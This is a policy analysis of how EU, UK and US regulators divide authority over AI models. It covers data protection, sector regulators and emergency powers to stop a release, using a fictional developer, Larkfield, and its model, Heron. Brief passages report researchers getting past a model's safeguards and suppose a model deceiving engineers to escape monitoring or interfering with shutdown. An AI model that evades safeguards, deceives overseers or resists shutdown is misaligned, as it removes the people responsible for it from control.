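### When is a model itself personal data?

The EDPB replied in December 2024 with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which rejects the argument that a model contains only numbers and therefore no personal data, because a model's weights can "absorb" information from which someone could later recover personal details.

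A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data by asking it questions, even by accident. The data protection authority must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be anonymous.

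The opinion sets no threshold for "insignificant". Suppose Heron, the model made by the fictional developer Larkfield, reveals a real person's details from its training data once in every million answers. At 100 million answers a day, that happens 100 times daily. Authorities might disagree about whether this rate is acceptable. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft on which the board has sought comments, may narrow the disagreement.

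If a developer uses personal data, it needs a legal basis. Asking everyone on the web for consent is impractical, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which has a three-step test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The developer must need the personal data. If Larkfield could train Heron just as well with fake names and email addresses, it should not use the real ones.
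3. People's rights must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect: someone who writes a public blog is in a different position from someone whose private messages leaked.

Larkfield can strengthen its case at the third step by adding safeguards that the law does not already require, such as letting people opt out before training starts or waiting between collecting the data and using it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, applies the same test to scraping and suggests excluding websites that clearly oppose being scraped.

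If training was unlawful, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as the order is proportionate. The opinion distinguishes three situations:

- The model still contains personal data and its developer uses it. The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes this use unlawful too.
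- The model still contains personal data and another company uses it. The authority considers whether that company checked how the developer had obtained the data.
- The developer has made the model anonymous. The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, unless new personal data comes in, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use.

The last rule is generous to developers, because Larkfield might pay a fine for its training and still keep a valuable model. The rule also makes an evaluator's extraction tests legally important, since they may determine whether an authority can act against the model.

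The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's strict rules on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics. The EU's Court of Justice has held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Taken literally, the ruling would make almost any dataset scraped from the web unlawful.

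### How the AI Act and the GDPR fit together

Under Article 2, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from narrow provisions such as those on testing for bias. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 adds that measures under the GDPR do not limit what authorities may do under the AI Act. A maker of a high-risk AI system must declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the board does not treat that declaration as conclusive.

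| | AI Office | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern with a model | Developers' duties and systemic risk | Personal data in training and answers |
| Search of the developer's premises | No | Yes |
| Strongest measure | Request that the developer withdraw or recall the model | Order the developer to erase its data or model |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million |

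Data protection authorities also enforce the AI Act for some uses of AI. Article 74 makes them responsible for high-risk systems in areas such as border control and justice, and for biometric systems used by the police. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces the Act for the EU's own institutions. These roles concern AI systems, and the Commission keeps its exclusive powers over general-purpose models.

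Data protection authorities and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can demand the documents that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and can ask for tests if the documents are not enough. The Act does not give them an equivalent right to the AI Office's evaluation of a model, so they would have to rely on the general duty of EU and national authorities to cooperate sincerely.

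In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice explained how competition authorities must cooperate with data protection authorities. A competition authority may consider whether a company broke the GDPR, but it must first check whether a data protection authority has already ruled on the same conduct, and it cannot contradict any such ruling. If it is unsure, it must consult the data protection authority. The AI Office would probably have to do the same if an evaluation raised questions about personal data.

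The Commission already consults data regulators under another law. In April 2026 it asked the EDPB to comment on its plan to make Alphabet share search data with competitors. The board's chair, Talus (2026), replied in May with suggestions and noted that the GDPR still applied in full to personal data in the shared records. Sharing confidential findings is harder, and the EDPB has called for a legal basis for exchanging information between regulators, according to a headline in *DMA and GDPR* by Croatia's data protection authority (AZOP).

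### Guidance and amendments

The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* announced in October 2025 that the board was working with the AI Office on joint guidelines about the GDPR and the AI Act. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a draft could come soon and a final version could follow by the end of the year.

The closest finished guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), on the Digital Services Act. It says a platform that identifies a systemic risk will probably also need a data protection impact assessment. The EDPB's summary of the public consultation (EDPB, 2026) notes that the guidelines treat the two laws as equal in rank and require authorities to interpret them compatibly. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, which is also an EU regulation.

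The EU has been amending both laws. In January 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS supported simpler procedures under the AI Act but warned against weakening fundamental rights (notice from Malta's authority, IDPC, *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*, 2026). One concern was a new Article 4a on using sensitive data to detect bias (Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*). They wanted to limit such use to cases where bias could do serious harm. Parliament and the member states agreed on the amendments in May (DLA Piper, *Innovation Law Insights*, 2026), and Parliament approved them in June.

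The proposed changes to the GDPR could matter more. On October 21 the member states backed a clause on using personal data to develop and run AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) says that companies could then assume their legitimate interest outweighs people's rights, without any new safeguards. In February the EDPB and the EDPS advised that a special clause was unnecessary, because developers could already rely on legitimate interest if they passed the test for it. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe another proposed exemption, for "residual" sensitive data left in AI training sets.

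The proposal was still in the legislative process on December 3 (Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*). If noyb reads the clause correctly, data protection authorities would lose much of their power over AI training, though they could still act on false statements, poor security and a lack of transparency.

### A conflict over one model

Suppose the AI Office evaluates Heron and finds its systemic risks acceptable. A month later the Irish data protection authority, which leads because Larkfield's EU establishment is in Dublin, finds that Larkfield had no legal basis for training Heron on posts from a patients' forum. It orders Larkfield to erase the posts.

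Larkfield must obey the order. The AI Office found no reason to act under the AI Act, but that finding does not protect Heron from other laws. Larkfield can challenge the order in the Irish courts, which can ask the Court of Justice to interpret the two laws. Other national authorities can object to the Irish authority's draft decision, and the EDPB settles disputes between the authorities.

The effect on Heron depends on whether the model is anonymous. If testers cannot recover the patients' details from it, Larkfield may be able to delete the posts and keep selling the model. If they can, the data protection authority could order Larkfield to retrain or erase Heron. Retraining would make the AI Office's evaluation outdated.

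Erasing the posts could also destroy evidence, since the AI Office might later need the training data to check Larkfield's claims about what Heron had learned. The Irish authority could instead order Larkfield to restrict access to the data until the AI Office had finished. This would delay the patients' remedy, so the two regulators should agree on a date for deleting the posts.

Both regulators can fine Larkfield if it has broken both laws in different ways. If the AI Office later found that Larkfield had also failed to assess a systemic risk, the maximum fines would be $105 million under the AI Act and $140 million under the GDPR, or $245 million in total, based on its latest yearly revenue of $3.5 billion.

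Two fines for the same conduct are harder to justify. If thieves stole Heron's weights and recovered the patients' details, poor security could violate both laws. EU law generally forbids punishing a company twice for the same facts, but the Court of Justice allowed exceptions in a 2022 case about bpost, the Belgian postal company, which the postal regulator and the competition authority had both fined. A second fine is allowed only if the laws pursue different aims and make the double proceedings foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalty is not excessive. A regulator that ignored the other's investigation would risk having its fine overturned in court.

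An auditor who reads the patients' posts, or gets Heron to repeat them, is processing personal data and needs a legal basis. The AI Office can rely on its official duties for this, but it must follow the data protection rules for EU institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces. In 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke those rules.

A private auditor's position is less clear. Under the GDPR, a contractor that processes data only on a client's instructions can rely on the client's legal basis. But an independent auditor should decide for itself what to examine, which tends to make it responsible for the data in its own right. It could then rely on legitimate interest for ordinary data, but patients' posts are sensitive and also need a specific exception. Article 4a does not provide one here, because it concerns bias.

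Auditors can reduce the privacy problem by replacing real names in the data with fake ones, searching the data without copying it, and running tests on the developer's computers. A law that requires audits should also state when auditors may use sensitive data and when they must delete it. Otherwise, a developer such as Larkfield could cite privacy as a reason to withhold the records most likely to embarrass it.

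### The United States

The FTC's main power is to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. An order can also require a company to delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. The remedy resembles the one in Opinion 28/2024, but the FTC's case depended on deception, while the GDPR requires a legal basis even when a company has deceived no one.

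The FTC has experience with private auditors too, and it is not encouraging. A 2012 order required Facebook to have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers concluded that the programme was working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that time Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, and the settlement barred assessors from relying mainly on management's statements.

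In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned the inquiry could change how it designs its models. The FTC is examining many of the same facts as an AI auditor, but it must find an unfair or deceptive practice before it can act. A published audit could help the FTC if the auditor's findings contradicted a company's advertising.

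About 20 states have general privacy laws, which their attorneys general mostly enforce. California also has a dedicated privacy agency. Under state law since 2025, an AI system that can produce personal information can expressly count as containing it. From 2028, the state's largest companies that handle a lot of personal data must report to the agency on independent cybersecurity audits. Larkfield could therefore need one auditor for Illinois's frontier law and another for California's privacy rules, and both might examine the same servers.

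## How does an AI audit body share authority with sector regulators?

Sector regulators apply the rules of their own field to medical devices, loans and cars, whether or not AI is involved. When several of these products rely on the same general-purpose model, one mistake by its developer can cause harm in all of them, and the regulators may have no authority over that developer.

### One fault in three products

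Suppose three companies build products on Heron, the model made by the fictional developer Larkfield. A medical company sells a triage tool that decides how soon a clinic should see patients who write in. A bank builds a tool to assess loan applications. A carmaker uses Heron to read temporary road signs for its driver-assistance system.

Larkfield then updates Heron, and the new version sometimes overlooks the word "not" in cluttered text. A patient writes that her chest pain has not gone away, and the triage tool puts her at the back of the queue. The bank rejects a man whose records state that he has not missed a payment. A car drives past a "Do not enter" sign into roadworks.

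| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | AI Office | No regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | No federal regulator; CAISI tests models by agreement |
| Triage tool | National authority for medical devices | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | FDA, if the tool counts as a medical device |
| Lending tool | National financial supervisor | Financial Conduct Authority | The bank's federal or state regulators |
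| Car | National vehicle approval authority | Vehicle Certification Agency | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |

Each sector regulator can act against the product's maker, for example by ordering a recall of the cars, but it normally cannot order Larkfield to repair Heron. It may also blame the maker for the one strange incident it sees, because nobody has told it about the other two.

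In the EU, the AI Office has authority over Larkfield, but its powers are poorly suited to this problem. The AI Act's duties on models mostly concern documentation, copyright and systemic risks, while overlooking the word "not" is an ordinary fault. Larkfield must disclose Heron's limitations to companies that build on it, so the Office could act if Larkfield had known about the fault and not disclosed it. Otherwise, the Office might have no violation to pursue. It could request a recall, but withdrawing Heron from the whole EU over this fault would probably be disproportionate.

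Larkfield would probably fix the fault anyway to keep its customers. The gap matters more when a repair is expensive or the developer denies that anything is wrong.

Lawsuits fill part of this gap. New EU liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, let an injured person sue the maker of a faulty software component as well as the maker of the finished product. An injured patient or driver could sue under these rules, but a rejected borrower could not, because the rules exclude purely financial losses.

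### Should regulators control the model, its uses or both?

One option is to leave everything to sector regulators. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, argued that a developer can improve a model in general but cannot guarantee that it will work well and fairly in every product. No test of the model can settle whether anyone should use it for a particular task, such as grading essays. Rules for models would also burden models that people use only for trivial purposes, such as fashion tips.

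Engler would make the company that uses the model responsible for the result. To make this fair, a developer that wanted to sell a model for sensitive uses such as hiring, medicine or lending would have to hand over the model itself and documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then attack, alter and test the model as often as it liked. Buyers who use a model through an API see less of it and pay for each request, which discourages routine testing. With its own copy of Heron, the triage company could have kept the old version until it had tested the new one.

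The best reply starts from Engler's concession that his proposal does nothing about what he calls proliferation harms, such as deepfakes and harassment, and probably makes them slightly worse. A person who asks Heron for help with a pathogen is not using a medical device, a bank or a car, so no sector regulator oversees that use. Engler thought that nothing done to the model could prevent such harms. This is still largely true of models that anyone can download, but developers that run models on their own computers can add safeguards and block users.

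His remedy has also become more dangerous. If every lender and device maker held a copy of a frontier model, thieves would have many more places to steal it from. Small companies would struggle to test such a model thoroughly, and companies that could would often repeat one another's work.

The opposite option is a central AI body that regulates products as well as models. Tutt's proposed agency for algorithms comes close because it could have kept self-driving software off the market. ControlAI's application licences would also bring products under an AI regulator. A central body could link the three incidents to Heron and make good use of scarce machine-learning engineers. But it would have to hire doctors, credit specialists and vehicle engineers, whom the sector regulators already employ. The carmaker might also have one regulator for its brakes and another for the software that applies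 them.

In the third arrangement, a central body audits the model and sector regulators judge its uses. Mökander and colleagues follow the same logic in proposing separate audits of models and applications, and EU law comes closest to this arrangement. Its weakness is that a fault may involve both the model and its use. Larkfield could say that the carmaker should have tested its sign reader, the carmaker could say that Heron was defective, and both could be right. This is still the best of the three because each regulator does the work it knows, but it needs someone with a duty to deal with these shared faults.

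### How the EU divides the work

Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises models, while national market surveillance authorities check most AI systems that are on sale or in use. The European Commission's *Article 74* assigns AI medical devices to the authority that already enforces medical device law. A bank's AI lending tool goes to the bank's financial supervisor, because the tool is directly connected with the bank's financial services. Supervisors of banks in the eurozone's joint supervision system should also tell the European Central Bank about anything that might affect its work. A member state can choose a different authority if it ensures coordination with the usual one.

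If a product law has an equivalent procedure for dangerous products, the authority uses that procedure instead of the AI Act's. This prevents parallel cases against the same product.

These authorities can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to develop it. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient. But the bank may have little information about how Larkfield trained Heron. If this prevents the bank's supervisor from finishing an investigation, the supervisor can ask the AI Office to obtain the information. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office must hand over whatever information it considers relevant, and must do so within 30 days.

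The check before sale also differs. A notified body normally certifies a triage tool of this kind, the bank assesses its own lending tool, and a vehicle authority approves the car's design. Unlike with medical devices, almost none of the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply directly to cars, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into vehicle law. Read literally, the Act therefore does not let the vehicle authority use the 30-day procedure, even though a misread road sign could kill someone.

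### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended this arrangement in July 2026. It gave the AI Office more authority over products that developers build on their own models, and moved some other products further towards sector law.

Before the amendments, *Article 75* let the AI Office monitor and supervise an AI system when one company had developed both the system and its model. The Office is now the only authority for these systems. Its authority also covers systems and models from different companies in the same corporate group, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to August 2, 2026. National authorities therefore no longer supervise Larkfield's compliance with the AI Act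 if it offers its own chatbot on Heron, but they do supervise another company that builds a chatbot on Heron.

There are exceptions for products under EU product laws, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. National authorities supervise these instead, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Larkfield's own triage tool would therefore stay with the medical device authority.

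Lending is more complicated because the exception covers only systems that financial institutions provide, and Larkfield is not a financial institution. If it sold a finished lending tool to the bank, the AI Office would supervise Larkfield as the seller, and the financial supervisor would monitor how the bank used the tool. If the bank built the tool itself, the financial supervisor would supervise the bank as both builder and user.

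The Office also gained the power to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff when it inspects one of these systems. It has no such power when it examines only a model. An inspection of Larkfield's chatbot could therefore reveal information about Heron that the Office would otherwise have to request, and the Office may use that information for any purpose under the AI Act.

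Industrial machines with AI are now grouped with cars, and the Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For medical devices and other products that remain under the AI Act, the Commission can waive duties that duplicate those in an equally protective product law. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which ones.

The amendments also postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) names the lack of technical standards as one cause of the delay. Until these duties apply, the authorities have to rely mostly on older laws.

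Certifiers may not be ready even by the new dates. A notified body for medical devices can now apply once to qualify under both the device rules and the AI Act, if the device rules provide for a single application. Existing bodies may also assess AI systems under certain conditions for 18 months, but that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties on medical devices begin. Each body must apply for the specific types of AI it wants to assess, and generative AI is a separate type. If too few bodies qualify, another queue could form like the one that followed the 2017 medical device rules.

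A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added a fine for failing to do so, which is the most useful change for the three-product case. Once the duty applies, the triage company and the bank could use it to demand notice of updates to Heron. The carmaker would have to negotiate for that notice, because the duty does not cover cars.

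### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has mostly followed the first arrangement. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields, but gave them no new powers. The regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which cannot give orders or settle disputes. Of the regulators responsible for the three products, only the Financial Conduct Authority is a member.

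This approach works reasonably well for the products. The British medical regulator can act against the triage tool as readily as its European counterparts can. But nobody has legal authority to examine Heron. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report from November, warns that developers' voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to restrict their deployment.

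The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate the many regulators that deal with some harm from AI. This gap can leave people without redress. Developers can also pass their liability on to the companies that use their models, even though those companies often know less about the risks. If Larkfield's contract passed on its liability, the triage company would have to pay for a fault it could not have repaired.

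By late 2026, the British government had not decided how far to regulate AI. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described it as struggling to agree on which risks the rules should address. That month, ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes it, Britain could gain some of the AI Office's powers without a general AI law. It is unclear whether ministers would use a cybersecurity law to investigate a triage error.

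A dedicated British AI bill looks further away. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Andy Burnham wants international principles before a bill. On November 30, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI.

### Medicines, banks and cars in the United States

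US regulators also concentrate on the product, but they are at very different stages.

The FDA opened a consultation in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, and that testing the underlying model would not be enough. The risk would depend on how strongly the device directs a decision and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The triage tool would score fairly high on both.

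The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should notice that an outside developer has changed the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the agency's options for controlling changes, which range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA approval before the change takes effect. Approving every update would be slow, but the triage company could not record a change to Heron if it did not know Larkfield had made one. Requiring notice from the developer and a fresh test of the device would be a sensible middle course.

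Final rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance came years later. Some tools may also escape review. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the agency clarified in January 2026 when software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device. A tool outside the definition could contain the same faulty version of Heron without the FDA examining it.

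Bank regulators have said less about generative AI. In April 2026 the three main federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank relies on faulty calculations. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

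Banks must still manage the lending tool's risks under the general rules, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, and fair lending law still forbids discrimination and requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. But neither the bank nor its examiner has specific guidance on how to test a tool like this one. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Although the technology's novelty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, the agencies should still give basic advice, such as testing each new version of a model before using it on loan applications.

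In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no regulator approves the vehicles before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls. Because the carmaker is responsible for faulty equipment it installed, including software, the agency can get the cars repaired without deciding whether Larkfield or the carmaker caused the crash. The public gets repairs quickly, but the fault remains in Heron, and the next company to use it is left to discover the fault itself.

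### How regulators could share the work

EU law usually names one authority for each AI system, which limits duplication, but it doesn't say who should lead when the same fault appears in several sectors. The body responsible for models is the natural choice. Any regulator that suspected a fault in a model could refer it to that body, which would have a few days to warn the other regulators and a few weeks to find the cause. At present, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but Article 88 of the AI Act sets no deadline for a reply. For systems that the AI Office supervises itself, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is too long when a fault is causing crashes.

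**Shared information.** The easiest improvement would be to record the model and its version in every incident report. Three reports that named the same version of Heron would reveal a pattern that three regulators working separately could miss. Sharing the details of an investigation is harder. The AI Office can use what it learns through its new inspection powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a financial supervisor could not use that information to judge whether a bank was financially sound. This limit protects companies that cooperate, but regulators should at least be able to warn each other about a danger to life.

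The Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint specialists and investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree. A medical device expert could help the office examine a health chatbot and learn more about language models in the process. However, the provision covers investigations of AI systems, not of a model alone. A national authority with only two AI specialists may also be reluctant to lend one. Britain's AI Security Institute could probably lend testers to sector regulators without any new law, so that regulators with existing legal powers could use its expertise.

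**A shared model audit.** The FDA's paper contains an early version of this idea, the "Foundation Model Device Master File". Larkfield would give the FDA a confidential file on Heron. With Larkfield's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the file could describe the origin of the training data, known failures, health-related test results and promises about updates. The file would not clear Heron for any medical use.

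Drug companies already do something similar. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a gel capsule manufacturer that does not want to reveal its ingredients to the companies that fill the capsules. The comparison explains the secrecy, but a capsule does much the same job whatever drug it contains, while Heron's behaviour depends on the instructions and data each product gives it. The FDA could learn from the file which version of Heron had trouble with the word "not", but not how often the triage tool would misjudge a patient.

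The file would also be voluntary, and Larkfield would decide what to put in it. It would be more useful if it included an independent audit and if bank and vehicle regulators could consult it too. Larkfield would then answer most questions about Heron once instead of three times.

If the auditor had missed the fault, all three regulators would rely on the same mistake, and nobody else might look for it. Each product maker should therefore still run its own short test whenever Heron changes. The triage company, for example, could put a few hundred old patient messages through the new version and have a nurse check every case in which the urgency changed.

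## Should an audit body be able to stop a release?

Most AI audits end in a report, and the developer decides how to respond. If an auditor found that a model could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, no state's frontier AI law would let the auditor or an official stop the developer from releasing the model.

Three bills in Congress would give federal officials more power over AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would bar developers from releasing a frontier model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act (2026), a House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident.

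### From publishing a finding to approving a release

| Power | Effect of a bad result | Where it exists or is proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | Customers and the press find out | METR's reports on Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Report to a regulator | Officials find out, and may fine the developer if it broke a rule | Illinois's audit; New York's proposed review; IVO assessments under the FRONTIER Act |
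| Order corrections | The developer must fix the fault or risk a fine | The EU's AI Office |
| Suspend or withdraw a model | The developer must stop offering or using it | The EU's AI Office; the FRONTIER Act; the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Require testing before release | None, as long as the developer cooperates | The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
| Require approval before release | The developer may not release the model | ControlAI's proposed licences |

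Several arrangements do not include even the first step. California's voluntary scheme and the White House accord let a company keep a bad result private. California, New York and Virginia do not require audits of frontier models, and the June 2026 executive order gives officials no power to act on their test results.

### Testing as a condition of release

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. At the time, the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

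The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, using attackers as skilled as those a model would face in real life. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not sell a model, give outsiders access to it or publish its weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, about a tenth of Larkfield's daily revenue, with no maximum.

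However, the bill sets no pass mark. The department would send Larkfield a report on the risks it had found, and Larkfield could release Heron even if the report was alarming. MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risks from AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), mainly because it would help the government understand what developers are building.

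The programme could still become an unintended veto, because the bill does not define participation or limit how long testing may take. Officials who disliked a model could keep asking for more material, and Larkfield could not safely release Heron while a request was open. A deadline for the department would prevent this.

The bill postpones the larger decision about permanent powers. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Measuring models before choosing powers makes sense while tests are immature, but a dangerous model could reach the public in the meantime. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes.

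### How the government stopped two models in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either one to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction on June 30.

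Researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about this, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. It adds that the government's testers at CAISI also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic then blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but this also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

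The legal basis was doubtful because the department relied on export law, and when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23. Four House members from both parties, including Obernolte, had already asked to see the legal authority, the technical evaluation and the conditions for restoring access (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)).

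Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. It launched the model more widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now has a licensing system that no law established. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration's framework for early access was still secret in October, so outsiders did not know whether developers could share covered models with other governments.

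### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could be narrow, such as one that let Larkfield keep offering Heron on its own computers but forbade it to publish the weights. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of Heron and later models trained largely on Heron's answers.

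| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with the facts and main reasons |
| Developer's chance to respond | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | An opportunity to request a hearing beforehand |
| Duration | At most 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Review | A hearing run by the Secretary or a chosen officer | The federal district court in Washington, D.C., then the appeals court |

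Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on Larkfield on June 1. Larkfield could request a hearing until June 11, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. The provisional order would expire by July 16. If the Secretary issued a final order that day, it would last until October 14 and could be renewed any number of times.

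Larkfield could challenge the final order in court, where a judge would have ten days to set a schedule. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary would have to lift an order once Larkfield met the order's conditions or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Congress would receive every order within three days.

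These are real protections, but no court could examine the evidence for a provisional order until a final order existed. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, a court might never examine it. The June stop lasted 18 days, and another stop of that length could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point, because a company could go to the appeals court without waiting for a second order.

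The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had published relevant methods, so a Secretary who published none would not have to prepare one.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal official can restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could cite a lesser security concern and use export law again. Under the bill, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the government could plausibly have described the Amazon finding as a lesser concern.

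The high threshold also means that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes. If Heron deceived Larkfield's engineers to escape monitoring, Larkfield might have to report it, but the Secretary could not intervene without a finding of imminent catastrophe. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this restraint one of the bill's strengths.

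The AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds, such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a model's interference with a shutdown instruction. But officials could act only after such an incident.

### The case for a power to block

Some harms can't be undone after a release. Recalling a model and compensating the people it harmed can deal with misjudged loan applications, but not with an epidemic. Opponents can answer that few models pose such a danger, and that a developer can withdraw a model from its own computers within hours. That is a good answer for faults that show up gradually, but not if an attacker needs to use Heron only once.

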